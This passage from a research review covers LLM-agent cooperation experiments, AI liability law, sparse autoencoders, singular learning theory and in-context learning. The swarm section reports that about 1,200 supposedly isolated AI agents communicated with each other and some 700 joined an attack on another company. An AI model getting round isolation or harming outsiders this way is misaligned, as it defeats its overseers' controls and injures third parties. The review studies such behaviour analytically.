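| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +1.23% | 14.29% | Much lower |
| GPT-4o | −1.65% | 1.65% | Little change |

Only Claude's average resources grew over the generations, and it succeeded in only three of the five runs. The first generation gave away an average of between 50 and 54 per cent in those three runs, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group has to start above some threshold of generosity to succeed, though five runs are too few to establish one.

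The strategies also became more elaborate. One Claude agent in the tenth generation opened with a donation of 62 per cent and gave less to anyone who had just donated under 24 per cent. A GPT-4o agent in the first generation opened with 20 per cent, and one in the tenth opened with 6 per cent. Claude's gains shrank when donors could see only one step back.

Selection may not have caused the changes. Claude may make a strategy more generous whenever it rewrites one, whoever won the previous round. Vallinder and Hughes noticed this possibility but had no control that could rule it out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included such a control in a different experiment, where agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned money by doing arithmetic. When the market fined wrong answers and altered copies of successful agents replaced bankrupt ones,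 accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. When chance alone decided which agents were copied, accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent. With ten runs, that second rise could be noise, but it shows how much of an apparent effect of selection might come from the rewriting.

The ranking of the three models is also out of date. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, asked models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do well by cooperating but each is tempted to betray the other. The more successful types then spread through a simulated population of 12. GPT-5.4 Mini's results were the most cooperative, with cooperation taking over in up to 70 per cent of runs, although OpenAI's model had come last in the donor game. The two results aren't directly comparable,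 because Zúñiga Bolívar measured how well the types of strategy did against each other, while Vallinder and Hughes let the models choose how generous to be.

Cooperation was much harder to sustain in large groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each chose a model and told it to act either selfishly or for the group. Users could copy one another's choices. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. In one game, players could contribute to a common fund that then grew and paid out equally to everyone. On a scale from the worst possible total payoff to the best, groups of four reached 65 per cent and groups of 64 only 4 per cent. Selfish instructions prevailed in groups of 64 in all three games tested. Players saw only how many others had cooperated in the last round, not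 who they were, so nobody could earn a reputation.

Reputation seems to strongly affect whether newer models cooperate. *CoopEval* (2026) found that all the modern models it tested defected throughout when social dilemmas had no added mechanism to support cooperation. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, ran a version of the donor game without generations, mostly on models from 2025. The four reasoning models never donated when players knew nothing about how others had behaved, but donated in 69 to 100 per cent of rounds when recipients could post public comments about donors.

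Those results fit the theory. If the game has no fixed end and everyone can see how others behave, self-interested players can sustain cooperation as long as they value the next round at least c/b times as much as the present one, where c is what the donor gives up and b is what the recipient gains. If the donor gives up 1 and the recipient gains 2, players must value the next round at least half as much as the present one. If the players know which round is the last, they have no reason to give in it, so they have no reason to give in the one before, and so on back to the start. The reasoning models mostly did not donate in games with a known end, even with gossip. Vallinder and Hughes kept the number of rounds secret, so their agents couldn't work backward from the last one.

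None of these newer studies repeats the ten-generation donor game. Current models might do better at it than GPT-4o did because they respond strongly to reputation, but they might also stop giving as soon as they can predict when the game will end.

### What can a colony do that an ant cannot?

Ants cooperate without reasoning about reputation. A hundred army ants on their own will walk in circles until they die, according to Reasonable Deviations' *Army Ants*, a summary of a 1989 article by the biologist Nigel Franks. A whole colony, however, can find its way through a rainforest. The ants that Lutz studied also build structures out of their own bodies, and no ant needs a plan of the whole structure. On a steep slope, for example, ants that slip can stop and cling on, and the others then walk over them.

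Lutz looked for abilities that groups of language models have but even a single, more powerful model lacks, and for new alignment failures that might follow from those abilities. Ammann and Nešić mention a range of experiments but don't report what he found. A group can do better just because it uses more computing power, since a hundred copies of a model get a hundred attempts at a problem. A fair test would give the group and the single model the same amount of computing power.

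NERDS, a research group in Copenhagen, describes a later study by Ariel Flint and colleagues in which groups of the same model, doing the same task, could reach opposite outcomes depending only on their size. Some groups settled on the opposite of what each member would have chosen alone. This supports Lutz's suspicion that one can't predict a group's behavior from its members, although making a different choice doesn't show that a group has gained a new ability.

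A second market in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment resembles an ant colony more closely. It charged agents for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote, but not for mistakes. Accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent as agents that wrote less survived and passed on their instructions. The group adapted to the charges even though no agent could have decided to trade accuracy for savings, since the agents had no memory and nobody told them how the market worked.

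*Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (2025), which cites Lutz's research on ants, tests whether language models can coordinate when each sees only its immediate surroundings and can barely communicate. In practice, agents may get round limits on communication. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined an attack on another company. Andrea Baronchelli, a co-author of the group-size study, calls the agents' behaviour "a form of collective cognition" in *AI: the swarm is here* (2026). However, the incident doesn't show whether a single stronger model could have done the same.

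### Charging developers for catastrophes in advance

Tort law can make developers pay for damage their AI agents cause, and developers who expect to pay have a reason to prevent it. Weil, a law professor, asked how to make this work for harms so large that no company could pay for them and no insurer would cover them. His proposal, as Ammann and Nešić summarise it, relies on strict liability and punitive damages.

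Under the ordinary rule of negligence, a victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. That can be very hard when even experts disagree about how to train a powerful AI system carefully. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm its system causes, however careful the developer was. California's lawsuit over the attack by OpenAI's agents alleges fault, calling the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in November 2026. In a strict-liability claim, the state would not need to show that the safeguards were inadequate.

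Strict liability alone doesn't solve the problem of very large harms. Suppose a project has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 million. But a company worth $100 billion can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is at most $100,000. The other 99 per cent of the risk falls on everyone else. A severe enough catastrophe might also leave no court to award damages.

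A court could collect the money earlier through punitive damages, which it adds to compensation. Suppose the same project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a smaller harm that does reach court. If the court adds $10 billion in that case, the developer's expected payment is a thousandth of that, or $10 million, which matches the expected harm from the catastrophe. In general, the extra damages are pL/q, where p is the chance of the catastrophe, L is its cost and q is the chance of the smaller case. If the developer could pay $100 billion after a catastrophe, the court should subtract that from L, which lowers the damages to $9.9 billion.

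The court would have to estimate p and q, and nobody can measure a one-in-a-million risk from a technology with such a short history. If the court put the risk at one in 100,000, the damages would rise to $100 billion. Ignoring the catastrophe would also be an error, because it sets p at zero. Errors about q can distort what developers do. Suppose a developer adds a filter that halves the chance of the smaller harm. If the court still awards $10 billion, the developer's expected payment falls to $5 million, even though the catastrophe is no less likely. To prevent this, the court would have to notice the change and double the damages.

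Many developers couldn't pay $10 billion either. The law could require them to insure against such awards. Insuring against a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 billion would cost around $10 million, plus the insurer's costs and profit. The insurer would also have a reason to check how safe the project was.

American law is a more immediate obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but this scheme needs them even when a developer has been careful. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards far above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If the smaller harm cost $10 million, a $10 billion award would be a thousand times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, and the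 potential victims of a future catastrophe would almost always be outside it.

The scheme also depends on smaller harms coming first. If an AI system behaved well until it could do enormous damage, a court might never get the chance to make its developer pay damages. If the smaller harm were as unlikely as the catastrophe, the formula would call for damages of $10 trillion, but a company worth $100 billion would again expect to lose at most $100,000.

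## What do the talks from neuroscience, physics and mathematics show about neural networks?

Several fellows studied how neural networks work internally. Matthew Clarke, who had built computer models of cancer, studied the features that researchers extract from language models. Guillaume Corlouer and Yevgeny Liokumovich worked on a statistical theory of which solutions a network learns. Nischal Mainali and Jan Bauer studied how a model learns from examples in its prompt.

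### Features that occur together

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network meant to separate these concepts. It approximates the model's activity at each token as a sum f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a fixed direction and each f is a strength. It is trained to reproduce the activity accurately while keeping most strengths at zero. Researchers call each direction, with its strength, a latent. Many latents respond to something recognisable, such as a day of the week.

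If every latent had a separate meaning, researchers could understand a model by labelling its latents one at a time. In *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, the post that grew out of Clarke's 2024 talk, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom tested whether latents are active independently. Suppose two latents are each active on 1 per cent of tokens. If they are independent, both should be active on 1 per cent of that 1 per cent, or 200 tokens in a sample of two million. A count of 2,000 would suggest that they tend to be active together, and a count of 5 would suggest that they exclude each other.

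Clarke and colleagues used seven autoencoders, with 768 to 49,152 latents each, for one layer of GPT-2 Small, and others for Gemma-2-2b, a larger and newer model from Google. Many pairs of latents were active together less often than they would be if they were independent, and some more often. The researchers report full distributions rather than a single ratio. PIBBSS describes the pattern as heavy-tailed, meaning that a few pairs are active together far more often than the rest.

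An autoencoder's latents can't be fully independent, because the concepts in ordinary text aren't. For example, latents for Monday and Tuesday should almost never be active on the same token, however good the autoencoder is. It matters more whether one can still interpret each latent separately.

To find out, Clarke and colleagues grouped latents that were often active on the same tokens. They measured the link between each pair by dividing the number of tokens on which both latents were active by the number on which at least one was, so that a latent active almost everywhere would not seem related to every other latent. They then dropped the weaker links until no connected group had more than 200 latents.

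One group of latents in GPT-2 Small has one for each day of the week and an eighth that looks like a second latent for Tuesday. The eighth is active alongside any of the day latents when the day's name has no space before it. Someone who examined it alone would probably have mislabelled it. In Gemma, the relative strengths of a "some of" latent and an "all of" latent distinguish phrases ranging from "many of" to "almost all of". Another group in GPT-2 Small responds to the word "how". In "how I train you", which could be part of a question or a statement, the latents for both readings are active.

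These examples show that some latents need to be interpreted together, but not how many. Clarke and colleagues searched the groups by hand for ones that made sense, and found that Gemma's were generally harder to interpret. *Features that Fire Together Wire Together* (Clarke, 2024), an abstract from October, states that only a subset of the groups could be understood by looking at features independently, whereas the December post describes latents as largely interpretable on their own.

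The post also reports that latents are active together less often in larger autoencoders, partly because each latent is active less often. In GPT-2 Small, the number of latents active on a token levels off at about 30 as autoencoders grow. If an autoencoder then doubles in size, the average latent is active half as often, and a typical pair is active together by chance a quarter as often. But pairs that are active together more often than chance also become less common. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a small autoencoder might have to combine latents for "red" and "circle", while a large one can have a single latent for "red circle".

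A less encouraging explanation is absorption, which *Broken Latents* describes. Absorption can happen when one feature always comes with another. For example, every mention of a dog is also a mention of an animal, so the autoencoder can use one latent instead of two by letting the dog latent represent both. The animal latent then comes to mean "animal, except dogs". The two latents no longer occur together, but the animal latent is harder to interpret. Clarke and colleagues suspected absorption in a Gemma group that covers the words "two" to "ten" but not "one". A fall in co-occurrence therefore doesn't prove that larger autoencoders have cleaner latents.

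Making autoencoders larger doesn't seem to settle what the basic features are. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared eight autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, the largest with 98,304 latents, and concluded that they do not reveal one standard set of features.

Newer studies mostly support Clarke's interest in groups. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) grouped latents with similar directions and found that a typical group in GPT-2 had about twice as many latents as the number of dimensions needed to capture most of its variation. The paper proposes learning such groups as units. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether groups in Gemma-2-9B represent mixtures of several hidden states. Five of the 13 most promising groups passed a prediction test that every control group failed.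 Changing the model's activity gave further support for that interpretation in only one of the five.

It is less clear that one can work out the meaning of a group of latents from its members. *PolySAE* (2026) points out that a standard autoencoder might represent "Starbucks" with a "star" latent and a "coffee" latent, just as it would a text that mentions both separately. PolySAE adds terms for interactions between latents. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) made controlled changes to the meaning of texts and found that the set of active latents did not change to match. Adding up the meanings of the latents worked on artificial inputs but apparently not on natural text. Clarke's examples from the days of the week and "some of" may therefore be unusually tidy.

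Training autoencoders differently might help. *MetaSAEs* (2026) penalises latents that can be reproduced by combining other latents. The penalty had small and mixed effects on co-occurrence in Gemma 2 9B, and the test used too little text to be conclusive.

### Where training settles

Large networks usually have many settings that fit the data equally well. Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, describes which of these settings a Bayesian learner would favour. Such a learner considers every setting at once and weights each by how well it explains the data.

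If the true value of y is always zero apart from random noise, the model y = abx is perfect whenever either of its adjustable parameters, a or b, is zero. Its perfect settings therefore form two lines that cross at the origin. The model y = a + bx also has two parameters, but it is perfect only when both are zero.

The difference is larger if we include nearly perfect settings. Suppose a and b range from −1 to 1, x has mean 0 and variance 1, and a setting is nearly perfect if its average squared error from the true function is below 0.0001. For y = a + bx, these settings fill a circle of radius 0.01, which is 0.008 per cent of the square of possible settings. For y = abx, they are the settings where ab is between −0.01 and 0.01, which make up 5.6 per cent of the square. As the permitted error ε shrinks, the first area shrinks in proportion to ε and the second roughly in proportion to √ε.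 The exponents of ε, 1 and 1/2, are the models' learning coefficients, written λ.

The learning coefficient, λ, measures complexity in the Bayesian free energy, which is the negative logarithm of the average probability that a model gives the data across its parameter settings. For n data points, the free energy is approximately nL + λ log n, where L is the model's lowest average loss. A lower free energy is better. With 10,000 data points, the second term is 9.2 for y = a + bx and 4.6 for y = abx, although both models have two parameters. If they fit equally well, this difference favours y = abx by a factor of about 100. A network with many parameters can therefore count as simple in Bayesian learning.

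Liokumovich, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, derived higher-order and constant terms of the free energy that this approximation leaves out, according to PIBBSS. These terms can matter because log n grows slowly. For example, a constant of 2 or 3 is not negligible next to a complexity term of 4.6.

He also extended the Jeffreys prior, a standard way to weight parameter settings before seeing data so that the results don't depend on how one writes the parameters. The usual formula fails for y = abx because one can always change a and b slightly without changing their product, which makes the formula give every setting a weight of zero.

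Real networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead. At each step, SGD takes a small batch of data and changes the network's settings slightly in the direction that reduces the error on that batch. The direction varies from batch to batch, which adds noise. Corlouer asked whether SGD ends up where a Bayesian learner would.

His post, *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, simulates models with one or two parameters, all of the form y = Q(w)x, where Q is a polynomial and the true answer is again zero. Each model has perfect settings with different amounts of flatness around them. With enough data, a Bayesian learner concentrates on those with the lowest coefficient. (The post's shorthand formula gives twice the standard values, but this doesn't affect the order.)

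| Loss | Standard coefficients | What SGD did |
|---|---|---|
| (w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴ | 1/2 at −w₀, 1/4 at w₀ | Almost all runs reached w₀ |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² | 1/2 on the line w₁ = 0, 1/3 at its centre | Runs moved slowly towards the centre |
| (w + w₀)⁴(w − w₀)⁶ | 1/4 at −w₀, 1/6 at w₀ | Runs that began near −w₀ stayed there |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴ | 1/4 on the line and at its centre | Runs stayed where they met the line |

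SGD agreed only roughly with the theory in the first two cases. In the first, Corlouer ran 10,000 simulations of 500 steps each. Runs escaped from the sharper minimum only if that minimum was sharp enough and the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, was above about 0.007. The agreement therefore depends on the learning rate, which Bayesian theory doesn't include.

The model y = abx shows why noise can move a run towards the centre. Suppose a is 0 and b is 2. The model is perfect, but a random batch still causes a small change to a. If g is the slope of the batch's loss with respect to ab, and η is the learning rate, SGD subtracts ηgb from a and ηga from b. Each step therefore multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²g². The gap between a² and b² shrinks while training keeps ab near zero, so both parameters move towards zero. With a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 20, the gap takes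 about 140,000 steps to halve.

If the model is y = a²bx instead, the noise disappears on the line a = 0. The changes to a and b are proportional to 2ab and a², so on that line both are zero for every batch, and a run that reaches it cannot move along it. Corlouer proved a more general version for models of the form he studied. Near a perfect setting, the noise in each direction is proportional to the curvature of the loss, so directions with no curvature get almost no noise.

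SGD got stuck in the third and last cases, but the third is stronger evidence against the theory. In the last case, the coefficient is the same everywhere on the line and only a logarithmic factor favours the centre, so even a Bayesian learner would concentrate there very slowly. In the third case, SGD disagrees more clearly with a Bayesian learner, which would eventually settle on w₀. But a Bayesian learner gives weight to both minima from the start, while SGD has to climb over the barrier between them. So the theory can be right about which solution is simpler even when training never reaches it.

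Later theory takes this into account. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker model SGD as a fluid spreading through porous material. They find that, with reasonable training settings, its long-run distribution within a region resembles a Bayesian one, adjusted for how easily SGD can reach each set of parameter values. An earlier paper, *Stochastic Collapse* (2023), showed that noise can draw large networks towards simpler subnetworks that SGD then cannot leave. The origin in y = abx is an example.

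Corlouer's results can't show how often language models get stuck, because his two-parameter models lack most of the ways around an obstacle that a large network might have. He also notes that developers don't usually train large models until they settle. His simulations are more useful as a warning that training may not follow the Bayesian prediction.

### Learning from examples in a prompt

A language model can learn a new task without any change to its settings. If a prompt lists French words with their English translations and ends with an untranslated one, the model will usually translate it. Researchers call this in-context learning.

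Mainali, a doctoral student in neuroscience at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, set out in his 2023 project to study language models with methods neuroscientists use on populations of neurons. Population geometry treats the activity of 1,000 neurons as one point in a space with 1,000 dimensions. Photos of different dogs produce a cloud of points, and photos of cats produce another. A flat boundary can separate the clouds if they are small and far apart, but not if they are wide or tangled. One theory, described on World Wide's *Neural Manifold* page, uses the shape of such clouds to predict how hard it is to tell two categories apart.

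The same measurements work on a language model's internal activity. For example, researchers could check whether adding examples to a prompt moves the clouds for two possible answers apart. That would show that the model has the information to tell the answers apart, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers would have to change the activity and see whether the answer changes, as in the tests on groups of latents.

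Mainali's 2024 talk was about models of in-context learning that are simple enough to solve. He and a co-author later published *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers and Its Application* (2025). A transformer is the type of network behind most language models, and a linear transformer leaves out the non-linear step that sets how much attention an ordinary transformer gives each part of the prompt.

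A linear transformer can learn a rule from examples in its prompt. Suppose the prompt gives two examples, x = 1 with y = 3 and x = 2 with y = 6, and asks for y when x = 4. The model can multiply x by y in each example, average the products to get 7.5, then multiply by the new x and by a fixed number, 0.4. The result is 12, which is correct because the rule is y = 3x. If the examples follow y = 5x instead, the same calculation gives 20. The number 0.4 is one divided by the average of x² in the examples. The model has to learn this number in training, but it can then handle any rule of the form y = ax as long as the inputs are similar to those it was trained on.

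Mainali's paper is about how a model acquires this ability. Earlier work had shown what algorithms trained linear transformers can carry out, and the paper adds exact equations for how they learn during training. The small example illustrates what such equations can explain. If the fixed number is the product of two weights that both start near zero, each weight changes in proportion to the other. Learning is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the product approaches 0.4. Someone who tested only the model's answers might think the ability had appeared suddenly, although the same simple process produced it throughout.

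The paper also applies its results to non-linear transformers. The exact solution doesn't hold for them, so it can only suggest what to measure. Experiments are needed to find out whether the same patterns occur in a large language model.

Bauer's 2024 project also looked at the geometry of in-context learning, focusing on chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes intermediate steps before it answers. PIBBSS describes the approach as computational neuroscience but reports no findings.

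### Which fields transferred well?

In its review of the first fellowship, in 2022, PIBBSS wrote that projects on prosaic alignment had faced the largest challenges. Projects on the theory of agents, complex systems and digital minds did better, and roughly half of them gained momentum. PIBBSS thought this was because these projects shared a vocabulary with existing fields. A decision theorist can work on how an AI agent should choose without learning much new, but an evolutionary biologist who wants to explain something about deep learning first has to work out what, if anything, in a network corresponds to a gene or to selection.

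Most of the successful projects on the foundations of prosaic alignment were by fellows who already knew machine learning. But there were only about five such projects, and the organisers themselves judged which ones succeeded. Fellows with machine-learning experience may also have chosen more manageable questions. The comparison with theoretical work is also hard to interpret, because a theory can seem promising for longer when no experiment can contradict it.

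A fellow from the 2023 cohort, whom Ammann and Nešić quote anonymously, learned that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" and that some might be useless for interpretability. The fellow still thought that population geometry was a good candidate for use alongside mechanistic interpretability, and that biological and artificial networks might share some regularities. This account is useful because the fellow tried to transfer the methods, but the fellow doesn't say which ones failed or how they were tested.

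In 2024, a mentor rated one interpretability paper at the 70th percentile. If that is accurate, a newcomer outdid most of the field after a few months. But the rating is one person's impression, and PIBBSS doesn't say whose paper it was. That year the fellowship also shifted towards present-day systems, had more senior fellows and gave them a longer stay in a shared office. Any of these changes could have improved the results, so the results don't show that one field transfers better than another.

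The projects suggest that mathematical and statistical skills transfer more easily than knowledge of living things. Clarke had used network models to look for combinations of cancer treatments. His study of latents also uses networks, but it doesn't depend on how tumours work. Corlouer and Liokumovich worked on a theory that was already part of statistics. Mainali's solvable model comes from machine-learning theory and can be understood without any knowledge of brains.

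This supports the fellowship as a way to bring capable researchers into AI safety more than it supports the original bet on parallels between natural and artificial intelligence. Population geometry would be a better test of that bet, because it applies a method developed for brains directly to language models. Ammann and Nešić describe the aim of Mainali's 2023 project but give no results. A result would be convincing if researchers used the geometry to correctly predict model behaviour that standard interpretability methods miss.
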